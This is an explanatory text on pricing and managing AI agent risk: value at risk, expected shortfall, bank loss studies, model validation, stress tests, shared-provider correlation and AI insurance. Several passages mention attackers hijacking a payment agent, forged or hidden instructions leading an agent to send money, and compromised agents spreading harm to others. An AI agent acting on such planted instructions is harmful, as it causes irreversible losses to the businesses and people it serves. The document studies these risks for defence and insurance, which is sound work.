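Comparability matters less to a company choosing between safeguards, so it can still use the loss distribution approach. But it should try more than one curve and check whether the choice of curve changes its decision.

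### Value at risk and expected shortfall

A spread of possible years is hard to compare with a limit, so analysts summarise it. Value at risk is the loss that the total will not exceed with a stated probability α, such as 95 percent:

VaR_α = the smallest amount ℓ for which P(L ≤ ℓ) ≥ α

Expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst 1 − α of cases, here the worst 5 percent. Li, Zhang and He (2026), in *Expected Shortfall Regression via Optimization*, write it as an average of value at risk over every probability from α up to 1:

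ES_α = 1/(1 − α) × ∫ VaR_u du, for u from α to 1

To see the difference, suppose again that every ordinary mistake costs $5,000, but that there is no forged-invoice fraud. Suppose also that each year there is a 1 percent chance that an attacker takes control of the payment agent and sends $20 million abroad. This adds 0.01 × $20 million, or $200,000, to the expected annual loss.

| Measure | Ordinary mistakes only | With the 1 percent chance of losing $20 million |
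|---|---|---|
| Expected annual loss | $50,000 | $250,000 |
| 95 percent value at risk | $75,000 | $80,000 |
| 95 percent expected shortfall | $85,000 | $4.08 million |

Value at risk rises by the cost of a single mistake. The theft happens in 1 year out of 100, and value at risk does not depend on how large the losses are in the worst 5. If the attacker could steal $200 million, value at risk would still be $80,000, but expected shortfall would be about $40 million. In the original case, expected shortfall is $4.08 million, and the theft accounts for $4 million of it because a fifth of the worst 5 percent of years contain a theft.

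A higher probability doesn't fully solve the problem. Value at risk is $95,000 at 98.5 percent and just over $20 million at 99.5 percent, so a manager who chose the level after seeing both results could make the agent's risk look small or large.

Value at risk can also be higher for a company than the sum of the values at risk of its departments. Suppose two departments each have a 4 percent chance of losing $1 million, independently of each other. Each has a 95 percent value at risk of zero. The chance that at least one of them has a loss is 7.84 percent, so the company's value at risk is $1 million. Expected shortfall does not have this fault. It is $800,000 for each department and about $1.03 million for the two combined, which is less than the $1.6 million sum, as it should be when the departments are unlikely to both lose money. In 2016 the Basel Committee chose expected shortfall to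 replace value at risk in its capital rules for trading losses.

The exact definition matters when losses take only certain values. The formula above always averages over exactly the worst 5 percent of years, while a common version averages all losses at or above value at risk. For the payment agent, the common version covers 5.8 percent of years, because many years have losses of exactly $80,000, and the result falls to about $3.5 million.

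Expected shortfall has a weakness too, because it depends on the part of the distribution with the least data. Nobody at the company has seen a $20 million theft. If the true chance of one is 0.5 percent, the expected shortfall is about $2.1 million, and if it is 2 percent, about $8.1 million. Value at risk stays at $80,000 in both cases only because it leaves out the theft.

### A proposed "AI value at risk"

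*An Artificial Intelligence Value at Risk Approach* (Enríquez, 2025) proposes a version of value at risk for AI that combines data protection, fairness, accuracy, robustness and security. In the paper's example, cybercriminals poison the data behind an automated selection system so that it favours men over women. Enríquez applies the FAIR method to this example, using invented inputs.

In the model, the attackers try between 1 and 10 times a year, most likely 5. Each successful attack costs the company $1,000 to $8,000 in lost productivity. There is also a 60 to 100 percent chance of fines and judgments, which cost another $4,000 to $14,000. Weak accuracy or robustness lowers the system's resistance to attack. The average annual loss across Enríquez's 1,000 simulations was $55,884.

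The system's resistance has little effect on the estimated loss. The inputs put the attackers' strength between 20 and 80 percent and the system's resistance between 10 and 30 percent, so nearly every attempt succeeds. Multiplying the average number of attempts (about 5.2) by the average cost of a success (about $10,800) gives about $56,000 without any simulation. Testing the system's accuracy would hardly change the result.

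The last step has a more serious problem. Enríquez found the ends of the simulated distribution unstable and cut off the lowest and highest 10 percent before calculating a "95 percent" value at risk of $81,589. That figure is roughly the 86th percentile of the full distribution, whose 90th percentile is $87,879. Losses would therefore exceed it in about one simulated year in seven, rather than the one in twenty that a 95 percent value at risk implies.

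The same procedure would give $70,000 for the payment agent and would never reflect the $20 million theft, however high a probability the company chose. Unstable results at the top of a distribution are a reason to run more simulations or admit that the tail is uncertain. Cutting off the tail removes the losses that value at risk is meant to measure.

Even if the calculation were fixed, data would still be a problem. The method needs the number of attacks, the share that succeed and the cost of each, including fines. Enríquez suggests estimating fines from the past decisions of data protection authorities, and expects fines by AI regulators to provide evidence on fairness later. Fines might help estimate the company's own losses, but they don't measure the harm to the women who didn't get the job.

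Records from related fields help with some inputs more than others. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) compared 10,037 public cyber incidents with a list of the types of loss an AI agent could cause. All but one incident fit at least one type, which supports the list, and about 93 percent involved exposed private data or secrets. The study doesn't use the incidents to estimate how often agents will fail, because they are not a sample of agents' work.

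Tests can fill part of the gap. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests using red-teaming to find how badly a system can fail, and simulations of ordinary use to find how often it does. Its longer-term aim is for the industry to develop actuarial tables like those life insurers use.

*Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) also proposes calculating value at risk and expected shortfall from simulated AI scenarios, but adds a rule for how the parts of a scenario depend on each other. It uses the results to assess whether AI reduces risk overall or just moves it. An agent that halved the number of payment mistakes but introduced the 1 percent chance of a $20 million theft would reduce losses in most years but make the worst years far more expensive.

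### AI investment and losses at American banks

Large American banks have to give the Federal Reserve a detailed history of their operational losses. McLemore and Mihov used these confidential records to test whether banks that invested more in AI lost more. Their data cover 36 banks from 2010 to 2018, with 259,408 losses of at least $20,000 each. Two commercial databases used in earlier research had far fewer losses, about 7,300 and 2,426, because they relied on public reports.

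The average bank lost $181 million a quarter. Misselling, broken rules and other problems with clients and products accounted for $128.7 billion over the whole period, about 70 percent of the total. Processing errors accounted for $32.2 billion, and the other five types together for $22.4 billion.

The records had no field for whether AI had caused a loss, so McLemore and Mihov compared each bank's investment in AI with its losses per dollar of assets the next year. They measured investment by the share of a bank's employees whose résumés showed AI skills, and controlled for factors such as size, growth and profitability.

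A one-standard-deviation increase in the AI share was associated with a 24 percent increase in quarterly losses. That is $68,416 for every $1 billion of assets, or about $12 million a quarter for the median bank in the sample. The number of very large losses also rose, by 22 to 30 percent depending on how McLemore and Mihov defined "very large".

Banks that were losing money might have hired AI experts to fix the problem, which would also produce a link between AI investment and higher losses. To check, McLemore and Mihov looked at where each bank's 2010 technical staff had gone to university. Banks with more graduates from universities strong in AI research found it easier to hire AI specialists later, and those universities had been strong in AI well before banks took an interest. The AI investment predicted by these university ties was still associated with higher losses. Losses also did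 not start rising before AI hiring did.

The connection was strongest for external fraud, followed by problems with clients and products. The evidence was weaker for system failures. For processing errors, which include most of the payment agent's mistakes, the estimate was positive but very uncertain and not statistically significant. Banks with stronger risk management had a smaller increase, but the risk management ratings covered only 17 of the 36 banks, and McLemore and Mihov had to reuse the 2013 ratings for later years.

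The extra losses appeared about a year after banks increased their AI staff, then faded. McLemore and Mihov attribute them to a transition in which banks connected AI to old computer systems and learned to use it. If so, a company that replaces its AI model every few months might never finish the transition.

This is good evidence that AI investment can raise familiar kinds of loss, at least for a while, but it is a poor source of numbers for today's agents. The data end four years before ChatGPT, when banks mostly used AI to make predictions for staff or other software to act on. The 24 percent figure also describes a difference in hiring, so a bank can't use it to predict what will happen if it gives one agent permission to make payments.

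### From defaults to harmful actions

Nagaraj and Lee, economists at the Federal Reserve writing in a personal capacity, start instead from the formula banks use for loans:

expected loss = probability of default × loss given default × exposure at default

If a borrower has a 2 percent chance of defaulting on $100,000 and the bank would recover 60 percent of it, the expected loss is 0.02 × 0.4 × $100,000, or $800. For an AI agent, Nagaraj and Lee replace the three factors with the probability of a harmful action, its severity and its reach:

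expected harm ≈ PHA × SGH × BR

The probability of at least one harmful action grows with the number of steps the agent takes before anyone checks it. With a chance h of harm at each of T steps,

PHA = 1 − (1 − h)ᵀ

At 0.4 percent per step, the probability is 4.7 percent over 12 steps and 9.2 percent over 24. Nagaraj and Lee describe the increase as faster than proportional, but in their formula, doubling the number of steps slightly less than doubles the probability.

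Severity is the size of the harm multiplied by the share that nobody can undo. If staff notice a wrong $12,500 payment in time in 80 percent of cases and recover the money in 75 percent of those, they recover 60 percent on average. The severity is therefore $5,000. Reach, which Nagaraj and Lee call blast radius, is how many accounts, records or dollars the action can affect. It includes what the agent could affect through permissions it seldom uses, because an attacker may use those permissions.

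Like the steps of the forged-invoice fraud, the three factors may not be independent. An attack can raise all three at once by making the agent act harmfully, hiding the evidence and giving the agent access to more accounts. Nagaraj and Lee simulated 500,000 customer-service sessions of 12 steps, with an attack in 3 percent of them. During an attack, the chance of a harmful financial action at each step rose from 0.4 to 18 percent, the recoverable share fell from 85 to 25 percent, and the reach grew two and a half times.

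Multiplying the averages gave an expected loss of $838 per session, but the simulated average was $1,775. The 99.9 percent value at risk was $373,084, and attacks accounted for 98 percent of the worst 1 percent of sessions. Nagaraj and Lee chose all the inputs for illustration and describe their figures as "existence proofs of structure", so a bank can't use the simulation to estimate the error from multiplying averages for a real agent.

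### What capital cannot repair

A bank covers ordinary loan losses with the interest it charges and holds capital for unusually bad years. Nagaraj and Lee argue that AI agents have no equivalent of capital.

Capital requires losses to be measured in a common unit. Lost money, leaked customer records and broken rules have no agreed exchange rate, and a formula that sets one makes a moral choice without stating it. Capital is also interchangeable, since a dollar of it absorbs a dollar of loss from any source, but an extra unit of a safeguard doesn't always reduce risk by the same amount. In the simulation, the first units of human review cut the 99 percent value at risk by $4,056 each, and the last by only $589. Finally, capital can only make up for harm that money can repair, and money can't make stolen data secret again.

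Nagaraj and Lee therefore express risk as the set of combinations of safeguards that would make the agent acceptable. In the simulation, they varied the amount of review and the ability to reverse or contain mistakes. About 53 percent of the combinations they tried were acceptable, and this fell to 38 percent when attackers were one and a half times as strong. Below a certain amount of review, no amount of reversibility was enough.

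Those results used value at risk. When Nagaraj and Lee applied the same limit of $2,500 per session to 99 percent expected shortfall, even strong review and reversibility together failed to meet it. An irreversible transfer, typically of about $80,000, still got through review in roughly 1 session in 1,500. Such transfers are too rare to affect a 99 percent value at risk, but they add about $5,300 to the expected shortfall, more than twice the limit. At a million sessions a year, there would be about 660 of them.

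They then prove a stronger result, that if the limit on irreversible harm is strict enough, the company cannot meet it through review or reversibility, however much it spends. Only prevention can meet it, by making the harmful action impossible. The proof assumes that review and reversibility have no effect on catastrophic actions, and the conclusion follows almost immediately from that. The assumption also conflicts with their own simulation, in which review blocked 90 percent of the harmful actions it examined, including irreversible ones.

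Whether the assumption holds depends on when the review happens. A clerk who approves payments before they leave can stop a transfer, but one who checks yesterday's payments can't. Nagaraj and Lee could reasonably call such approval a form of prevention, but then the proof covers less of human review than it first appears to.

The example of an irrevocable payment is weak support for the argument about capital. A bank rarely gets all its money back from a borrower who defaults, and capital exists to cover such losses. If the payment company had $20 million in reserve, it would survive the theft. The argument is much stronger for deaths, or for secrets that a thief has published. Compensation may help the victims or their families, but it doesn't undo the harm, and a company could meet any capital requirement while continuing to cause it.

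Even for financial losses, prevention can be far cheaper than holding a reserve. Suppose the company's bank refuses to send more than $200,000 a day to accounts the company has never paid before, and staff would notice a theft within a day. The attacker's chance of success is still 1 percent, but the 95 percent expected shortfall drops from $4.08 million to about $119,000.

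## Checking risk models with backtests, independent validation and stress tests

The payment company's figures for a bad year all come from a risk model, and the company doesn't yet know whether the model is right. Banks face the same problem when they estimate trading losses, but they can check their models unusually well because a trading desk produces a new result every working day.

### Counting the bad days

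In a backtest, a bank compares its past predictions with what happened. The Basel Committee's version uses a one-day value at risk at 99 percent, the loss that the bank should exceed on only one day in 100. A day with a larger loss is called an exception. A year has about 250 trading days, so an accurate model should produce 250 × 0.01, or 2.5, exceptions a year on average.

The count varies by chance. If exceptions are independent, the probability of exactly k of them is

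P(k) = C(250, k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. The Committee divides the possible counts into three zones. The last two columns give the chance of landing in each zone for an accurate model and for one whose losses exceed value at risk twice as often as they should.

| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Increase in capital multiplier | Accurate model | Twice as many exceptions |
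|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | None | 89% | 44% |
| Yellow | 5 to 9 | 13 to 28% | 11% | 53% |
| Red | 10 or more | 33% | 0.03% | 3% |

Regulators set a bank's required capital by multiplying the bank's own estimate of its risk by a number called the capital multiplier. A higher multiplier after a bad backtest costs the bank money. In the yellow zone, the bank can try to persuade its supervisor that it was unlucky. In the red zone, the supervisor presumes that the model is wrong.

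With these cutoffs, about one accurate model in nine lands in the yellow zone, while a model that produces exceptions at twice the intended rate still has a 44 percent chance of a green result. Lowering the cutoffs would catch more bad models but also penalise more good ones.

The count also does not reflect the timing or size of the losses. Five exceptions in one week suggest that the model reacts too slowly when markets change, but they count the same as five spread over a year. A loss one dollar above value at risk counts as much as one that ruins the bank. Expected shortfall reflects the size of losses but depends on the rare days with the largest losses, so the Committee kept value at risk for this backtest.

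### Frequent errors and rare disasters

The payment company can run a similar test on its agent's ordinary mistakes. The risk model predicts an average of 10 uncaught mistakes a year, with more than 15 in about one year in 20. If the true average is 20, the count will exceed 15 in about 84 percent of years, so one year of records will probably show that the model's estimate is too low.

This assumes that the company keeps the same agent all year. If it replaces the underlying AI model every three months, it should expect only 2.5 mistakes from each version. To keep false alarms about as rare, it would have to set the alarm to go off at more than 5 mistakes. A version that made mistakes at twice the predicted rate would then have only a 38 percent chance of setting off the alarm before the company replaced it.

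The test hardly works for the $20 million theft, which the risk model gives a 1 percent chance each year. Ten years without a theft would have a probability of about 90 percent if that figure is right, and about 60 percent if the true chance is 5 percent. Such a record is therefore only 1.5 times as likely under the company's estimate as under one five times higher. A theft in the first year would be stronger evidence that the estimate is wrong, but the company would get that evidence only after losing the money.

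A risk model that left out the theft would do almost as well in a backtest of value at risk, because the theft raises the 95 percent figure by only $5,000.

Safeguards make the record even harder to interpret. If the company caps transfers to new accounts and then loses nothing, the cap may have stopped a thief, or nobody may have tried to steal. Recording blocked transfers as well as losses would help distinguish these two cases.

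### Independent validation in American banks

When there are few outcomes to compare with a model's predictions, it matters more whether someone competent has tried to find fault with the model. For fifteen years, the main American guidance on such scrutiny was SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, issued it in April 2011.

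On April 17, 2026, the regulators replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). Both rely on "effective challenge", critical review by people who did not build the model. Under the new guidance, these reviewers need enough expertise to criticise the model, enough independence to be objective and enough influence to get it changed.

For the payment company, a reviewer would begin with the model's design. She would ask where the 1 percent chance of theft came from and why the analysts chose their curve for the cost of mistakes. She would then compare the predicted number of mistakes with the actual number. After approving the model, she would keep checking that its assumptions still held. If the agent's workload rose from 200,000 payments a year to 800,000, for example, the old estimate would no longer apply.

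The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for ignoring it, but they can still act if poor management of models leads to illegal or unsafe practices. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI on the grounds that both are new and changing quickly, but it covers older kinds of AI, such as a machine-learning system that scores loan applications.

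This exclusion covers the AI system but may not cover the calculation of its risk. The guidance defines a model as a complex method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates. A simulation of an agent's yearly losses seems to fit that definition. Multiplying 10 mistakes by $5,000 does not, because the guidance excludes simple arithmetic. A large bank may therefore have guidance on how to validate its estimate of an agent's losses, but none on how to validate the agent itself.

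The OCC partly filled this gap in November 2026 with a framework for its examiners, aimed mainly at generative and agentic AI. The framework calls AI "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term. The OCC (2026) advises examiners to focus on the consequences of a failure rather than the sophistication of the technology. A simple agent that follows fixed rules but can make payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft internal documents. The April guidance excludes simple rule-based software such as this agent.

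The framework doesn't bind banks either. It sets no new requirements and treats the principles of model validation as potentially useful for AI rather than as rules, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). Banks may adapt these principles to systems that give different answers to the same question or that an outside provider keeps updating. The framework suggests monitoring rare harmful events as well as average performance. In April, the regulators were planning to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026).

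A bank that rents an AI model from an outside provider may not be able to see the model's code or training data, so a reviewer has to test the model without them. If the provider then updates the model, those tests may no longer apply, even though the bank has changed nothing.

Reviewers of catastrophic AI risk models also lack an agreed standard. The European Union's Code of Practice for developers of the most advanced AI calls for "state of the art" risk modelling, but Jackson and colleagues point out that the Code does not define the term and that experts do not agree on what it means.

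### Testing assumptions, parts and rival models

A reviewer who cannot check a model's final answer can still find out which assumptions it depends on by running a sensitivity test, which means changing an input and recalculating the result. The test is most useful when the reviewer looks for the input value at which the company's decision would change.

Suppose the payment company has decided to phone suppliers about new bank details and to buy the forgery detector. If both work as expected, they reduce its expected loss from forged invoices from $46,250 a year to $5,550. Ordinary mistakes add $50,000, for a total of $55,550, leaving aside the $20 million theft. The total would exceed the $75,000 limit if the cost of mistakes rose by 39 percent, which would take about 14 mistakes a year instead of 10, whereas fraud losses would have to reach 4.5 times the new estimate. The reviewer should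 therefore check the estimate of mistakes first, even though the company knows less about fraud.

She should also test the model's structure, because varying only the average success rates of the agent and the staff would miss the effect of forgeries good enough to fool both.

The company can also check individual parts of the model against real outcomes. It might slip 200 harmless forgeries into the invoices that staff review. Suppose the model predicts that staff will miss about 100. If they miss 130, chance is a very unlikely explanation, and the company has found an error in the model without waiting for a real fraud. The Federal Reserve's guidance recommends comparing outcomes with predictions when a model relies heavily on expert judgement, but for most AI risk models, companies can do this only for individual parts.

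A risk model can be inaccurate overall even if each of its parts is accurate. The company's test forgeries may be easier to spot than a professional criminal's, and the model may leave out a route to harm or, like the Reactor Safety Study, handle common-cause failures poorly.

Rival models can expose such omissions if separate teams build them. Suppose three teams estimate the yearly chance of the $20 million theft at 0.2, 1 and 5 percent, an average of about 2.1 percent. If the company starts by trusting the teams equally, ten years without a theft is too short a record to show which estimate is right. Bayes' rule shifts some weight toward the lower estimates, but the average falls only to about 1.6 percent.

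But the company may not need to settle it. Its bank can limit transfers to new accounts to $200,000 a day, which would reduce the loss from a theft by $19.8 million if staff noticed within a day. Even on the lowest estimate, this saves an average of 0.002 × $19.8 million, or $39,600 a year. If the limit costs less than that to run, it is worthwhile under all three models.

Agreement between the three teams would mean less if they had all used the same data or consulted the same AI system.

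### Stress tests and working backward from failure

A stress test does not require a probability. The analyst chooses a severe but plausible event, works out what it would do to the company, and checks whether the company would survive. For example, the payment company could suppose that its AI provider goes offline for a week at the end of the month. It would then have to find out whether its remaining staff could pay 4,000 bills by hand, which suppliers would stop deliveries, and how much that would cost.

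The result of a stress test depends on who chooses the event and how severe they make it. A company can pass easily by assuming a two-hour outage. The company also has to allow for several failures at once, because the same cyberattack may take a provider offline and affect the company's bank.

In a reverse stress test, the analyst starts with the company's failure and asks what could cause it. Bank regulators promoted this method after the 2008 financial crisis, when ordinary stress tests had often been too mild. Suppose the payment company has $3 million in cash and would fail if it ran out. With the limit on transfers to new accounts, a thief could take that much only if the theft went unnoticed for about 15 days.

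An agent could use up the extra $3 million faster by paying every existing supplier's bill twice. If the company normally pays these suppliers $1 million a day, the money would be gone in three days. The limit wouldn't stop these payments because it applies only to new accounts. Most suppliers would eventually return the money, so a model of final losses would show only a small loss, but the company might be unable to pay wages in the meantime. A daily limit on total payments would block the duplicate payments.

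A reverse stress test can add scenarios to the risk model as well as check existing ones. It cannot show how likely those scenarios are, and analysts can still overlook a route to failure. But starting from a failure, such as an empty bank account, makes it harder to ignore events merely because they have never happened.

Central banks use stress tests to study the whole financial system. In October 2026, the Bank of England was considering a stress test of AI's effect on the financial sector, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026). In November, it confirmed that its 2027 test of operational resilience would include threats from advanced AI. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that the test will examine how financial institutions would respond to sophisticated cyber incidents and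 the resulting disruption. A separate exercise will look at how the authorities would coordinate if several incidents happened at once.

A test of cyberattacks and outages would cover only part of the danger. The Bank has also warned that AI agents at different firms could respond to similar information and make market swings worse, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). If each firm calculates its losses assuming it can sell shares at today's price, every firm may pass the test. But if all their agents try to sell at once, the price will fall and the losses will be larger than calculated. To show this, a stress test has to feed the firms' reactions back into the scenario.

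### When many firms rely on the same AI model

A bank with thousands of borrowers can expect much of their bad luck to average out. AI failures average out in the same way only if they are independent. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warns that advanced AI is deepening connections across the financial system through common technologies and providers.

The effect on diversification follows from the formula for the variance of an average. Suppose that n firms have losses L₁ to Lₙ, each with variance σ², and that the correlation between any two of them is ρ. The variance of their total loss has two parts. The firms' own variances add up to nσ². There are also n(n − 1) ordered pairs of different firms, and each pair contributes ρσ². Dividing the total loss by n to get the average divides its variance by n², so

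variance of the average = [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] / n² = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

As the number of firms, n, grows, (1 − ρ)/n shrinks toward zero, but the correlation, ρ, doesn't change. If the losses are independent, an average over 100 firms has 1 percent of a single firm's variance. With a correlation of 0.2, it has 20.8 percent, about the same as an average over five independent firms. Adding a million more firms would only reduce it to about 20 percent.

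Much of the correlation may come from shared providers. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that over 80 percent of deployments depend on just three providers of AI models. If three providers split 80 percent equally, the chance that two randomly chosen deployments use the same one is at least 3 × 0.267², or about 21 percent, and an unequal split would make it higher. Suppose that the correlation between two firms' losses is 0.5 if they share a provider and zero otherwise. The average correlation is then about 0.11, so at least 11 percent of the variance would remain however many firms there were. The 80 percent is a market figure, but the 0.5 is invented, and nobody has a long enough record of AI failures to measure that correlation well.

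Variance also gives little idea of how bad the worst years could be. Suppose that 100 firms each have a 1 percent chance a year of losing $20 million to theft. If the thefts are independent, the chance that ten or more firms are hit in the same year is less than 1 in 10 million. If every theft depends on one flaw in a shared AI model, there is a 1 percent chance each year that all 100 firms are hit together and lose $2 billion in total. The expected total loss is $20 million a year in both cases, and each firm's own risk is the same, so no firm could discover the difference by backtesting its own losses.

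Nagaraj and Lee reach a similar result for groups of AI agents built on the same model. They prove that the expected shortfall from a shared fault can't fall below a certain floor, however large the group becomes. Adding backup agents with the same fault doesn't lower that floor.

They also study failures that spread from one agent to another. If each compromised agent compromises 0.8 others on average, an incident that starts with one agent will reach about five in total before it dies out. If the figure is 1.2, the incident can spread through much of the network. Dividing the network into segments can keep the figure below 1. But a compromised agent might also persuade others to take harmful actions, which segmentation may not prevent even if it blocks technical attacks.

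Agents can fail together even without a shared fault if they copy one another. In a simple case, each agent gives half its weight to what the others are doing, which doubles the impact of a shock that affects them all. Nagaraj and Lee show that copying each other more under stress can itself make agents' failures correlated.

A shared model is more dangerous when someone attacks it deliberately. Finding a flaw may take a criminal the same effort whether ten firms use the model or a thousand, but the possible reward grows with every firm that uses it. Nagaraj and Lee find that, under these conditions, the floor rises as more firms share the model.

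These results describe how losses would behave under stated assumptions. The numbers are again illustrative, and Nagaraj and Lee regard fitting the models to real data as the main unsolved problem. The floor follows from assuming a shared fault, just as the remaining variance follows from assuming a positive ρ. A regulator would need to know how large the floor is, which can't be derived from the theory.

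If firms used different AI models, they would be less likely to fail together, but some would have to use a less reliable model. Suppose the best model has a 1 percent chance a year of a serious flaw and the next best has a 3 percent chance. If all firms use the best one, there is a 1 percent chance each year that they all fail together. If half switch to the next best, the average firm's risk doubles to 2 percent, but the chance that all firms fail in the same year drops to 0.03 percent, provided the flaws are independent. They may not be, since developers use similar methods and training data, and an attack on one model may work on another.

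Each firm would prefer that another firm use the weaker model. Nagaraj and Lee find that firms similarly underfund prevention because some of the benefit goes to others. They argue that regulators should limit shared dependence on any one AI model before a failure, because monitoring cannot remove that dependence afterward.

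## Insurance as a way to price AI risk and set conditions

A company that can't get rid of a risk can pay an insurer to take it on. The insurer loses money if it prices the risk too low, so it has a better reason than most reviewers to get the estimate right. It can also refuse to cover a company that won't take precautions.

### From expected loss to premium

The payment company has little reason to insure its agent's ordinary mistakes, which cost about $50,000 a year. If 30 percent of every premium goes to the insurer's expenses and profit, covering these mistakes would cost at least $71,000 a year. Policies usually leave such losses to the client through a deductible, the amount the client pays before the insurer pays anything. The company has more reason to insure against the $20 million theft, because it is rare and could bankrupt the company.

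Suppose an insurer covers 100 such companies, each with a 1 percent chance of the theft each year. The expected loss is $200,000 per client. The insurer also needs capital for bad years, and regulators typically require enough to survive all but the worst year in 200. If the thefts are independent, the insurer has to be able to pay for four in one year, or $80 million. Premiums already provide for the expected $20 million, so investors have to put up the other $60 million, or $600,000 per client. If they want a return of 10 percent a year, that adds $60,000 per client. The premium is then:

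premium = (expected loss + cost of capital) / (1 − share for expenses and profit)

This gives $260,000 / 0.7, or about $371,000. But the insurer doesn't know that the chance of theft is 1 percent. If it gives equal weight to 0.2, 1 and 5 percent, the expected loss more than doubles. The insurer also needs more capital, because if the true figure is 5 percent, it has underestimated the risk for all 100 clients. The last column of the table shows the case where the chance is 1 percent but every theft would come from one flaw in a shared AI model.

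| Cost per client | 1 percent chance, independent thefts | Chance of 0.2, 1 or 5 percent | 1 percent chance, one shared flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $200,000 | $413,000 | $200,000 |
| Cost of capital | $60,000 | $159,000 | $1,980,000 |
| Expenses and profit | $111,000 | $245,000 | $934,000 |
| Premium | $371,000 | $817,000 | $3,114,000 |

The shared flaw makes the premium more than eight times as high without changing the expected loss. Few companies would pay $3.1 million a year for $20 million of cover.

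A condition in the policy can lower the price more than a better estimate would. If the insurer requires the $200,000 daily limit on transfers to new accounts, every figure in the table falls by 99 percent. The first premium drops to about $3,700, low enough that the company might decide to bear the risk itself.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes a similar formula for AI agents:

premium = severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation / (1 − profit margin)

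Exposure is how much the client uses AI. The proposal would measure this directly because revenue and headcount are poor guides to it. The system and sector factors adjust for the agent's design, its safeguards and the industry it works in. Accumulation is the charge for losses that could hit many clients at once. That one factor would have to be about 8 to turn the first premium in the table into the last, and insurers have almost no data to choose it with.

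### Which AI risks insurers can cover

Some risks have no price that both the insurer and the buyer would accept. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses six criteria for whether a risk is insurable, adapted from Berliner's 1982 list. The table applies them to the payment agent and to AI disasters that harm society as a whole.

| Criterion | Payment agent's errors | Catastrophic AI harm |
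|---|---|---|
| The loss happens by chance | Yes | Not if someone misuses AI deliberately |
| The insurer can estimate likelihood and size | Roughly, from a year's records | No record to use |
| Clients' losses are independent | Mostly, apart from faults in a shared model | No |
| The largest possible loss has a limit | Yes, with a cap on payments | No practical limit |
| Both sides can accept the price | Probably | Only for a small part of the harm |
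| Cover doesn't encourage carelessness or deliberate loss | A deductible helps | Developers already escape most of the cost |

Agents with a narrow job, such as paying bills, come fairly close to meeting the criteria. Their record also seems to be improving. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, AI incidents roughly doubled each year between 2023 and 2025 while use grew by about 350 percent a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80 percent over that period. The data are too noisy to support a firm conclusion, and the worst incidents seem to be getting worse. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy. By 2025, people were suing AI companies over deaths. An insurer might have to raise its prices even as the incident rate falls, because the largest losses determine how much capital it needs.

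Clients also know more about their own safeguards than the insurer does, which can lead to what economists call adverse selection. Suppose that half of all companies limit transfers and have an expected loss from theft of $2,000 a year, while the other half don't and have an expected loss of $200,000. An insurer that can't tell them apart has to charge at least the average, $101,000. The careful companies won't pay that, and once they leave, the price has to rise to at least $200,000.

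Catastrophic AI harm fails nearly every test of insurability. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* predicts that private insurers will offer limited cover for AI disasters that cost up to $50 billion and almost none for larger ones. Kevin Kalinich of Aon, an insurance broker, told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a very large loss at one client but couldn't readily price an AI provider's mistake that hit many clients at once. Leung and colleagues think that clients' shared dependence on a few providers is the only truly new limit on insurability they found.

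### What policies now cover and exclude

Until recently, most business insurance policies did not mention AI. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, explains that insurers ended up covering AI losses because their policies did not exclude them, which lawyers call "silent AI". As of March 2026, over 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents was of this kind, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. Insurers had not priced these losses into their premiums.

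In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts the standard forms behind most American general liability policies, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. General liability insurance pays when a business injures other people or damages their property. It also covers "personal and advertising injury", which includes libel. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, lists three forms:

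| Form | What it excludes if it arises out of generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under cover for products and completed work |

The wording defines generative AI broadly, as any machine-learning system that can "create content or responses" after training on data. That includes both a chatbot that answers questions and an agent that moves money, though their risks are very different. The words "arising out of" could also cause disputes. If an engineer used AI to help design a ladder and the ladder collapsed, a court might have to decide whether the injury arose out of AI or out of the engineer's failure to check the design.

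Some large insurers, including W. R. Berkley and Cincinnati Financial, have filed their own exclusions. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reported 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force in August. That is a small number in a country with millions of businesses. The article also reported that no "admitted" product (one from a state-licensed insurer) was available to replace the lost cover. A lawyer Jergler interviewed in July expected the extent of the exclusions to become clear only as policies came up for renewal. Exclusions are also spreading through professional liability policies, according to *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026).

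The new general liability forms would make little difference to the payment company's claim for the theft, because such policies cover harm to others, not the policyholder's own stolen money. The company would have to claim on a crime or cyber policy. The insurer might object that nobody broke into a computer, since the agent sent the money itself after reading a forged instruction. Leung and colleagues raise a similar unsettled question, whether tricking an AI model with hidden instructions counts as "unauthorized access" under a cyber policy.

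Other insurers now sell policies that explicitly cover AI. Munich Re has insured companies against model drift since 2018. In April 2025, Armilla launched a policy backed by the Lloyd's of London insurance market, and its public materials emphasise hallucination and liability. Coalition covers the response to deepfakes. Policies designed for AI have limits of up to $50 million, which would be enough for the payment company but is perhaps a hundredth of what the largest users will want.

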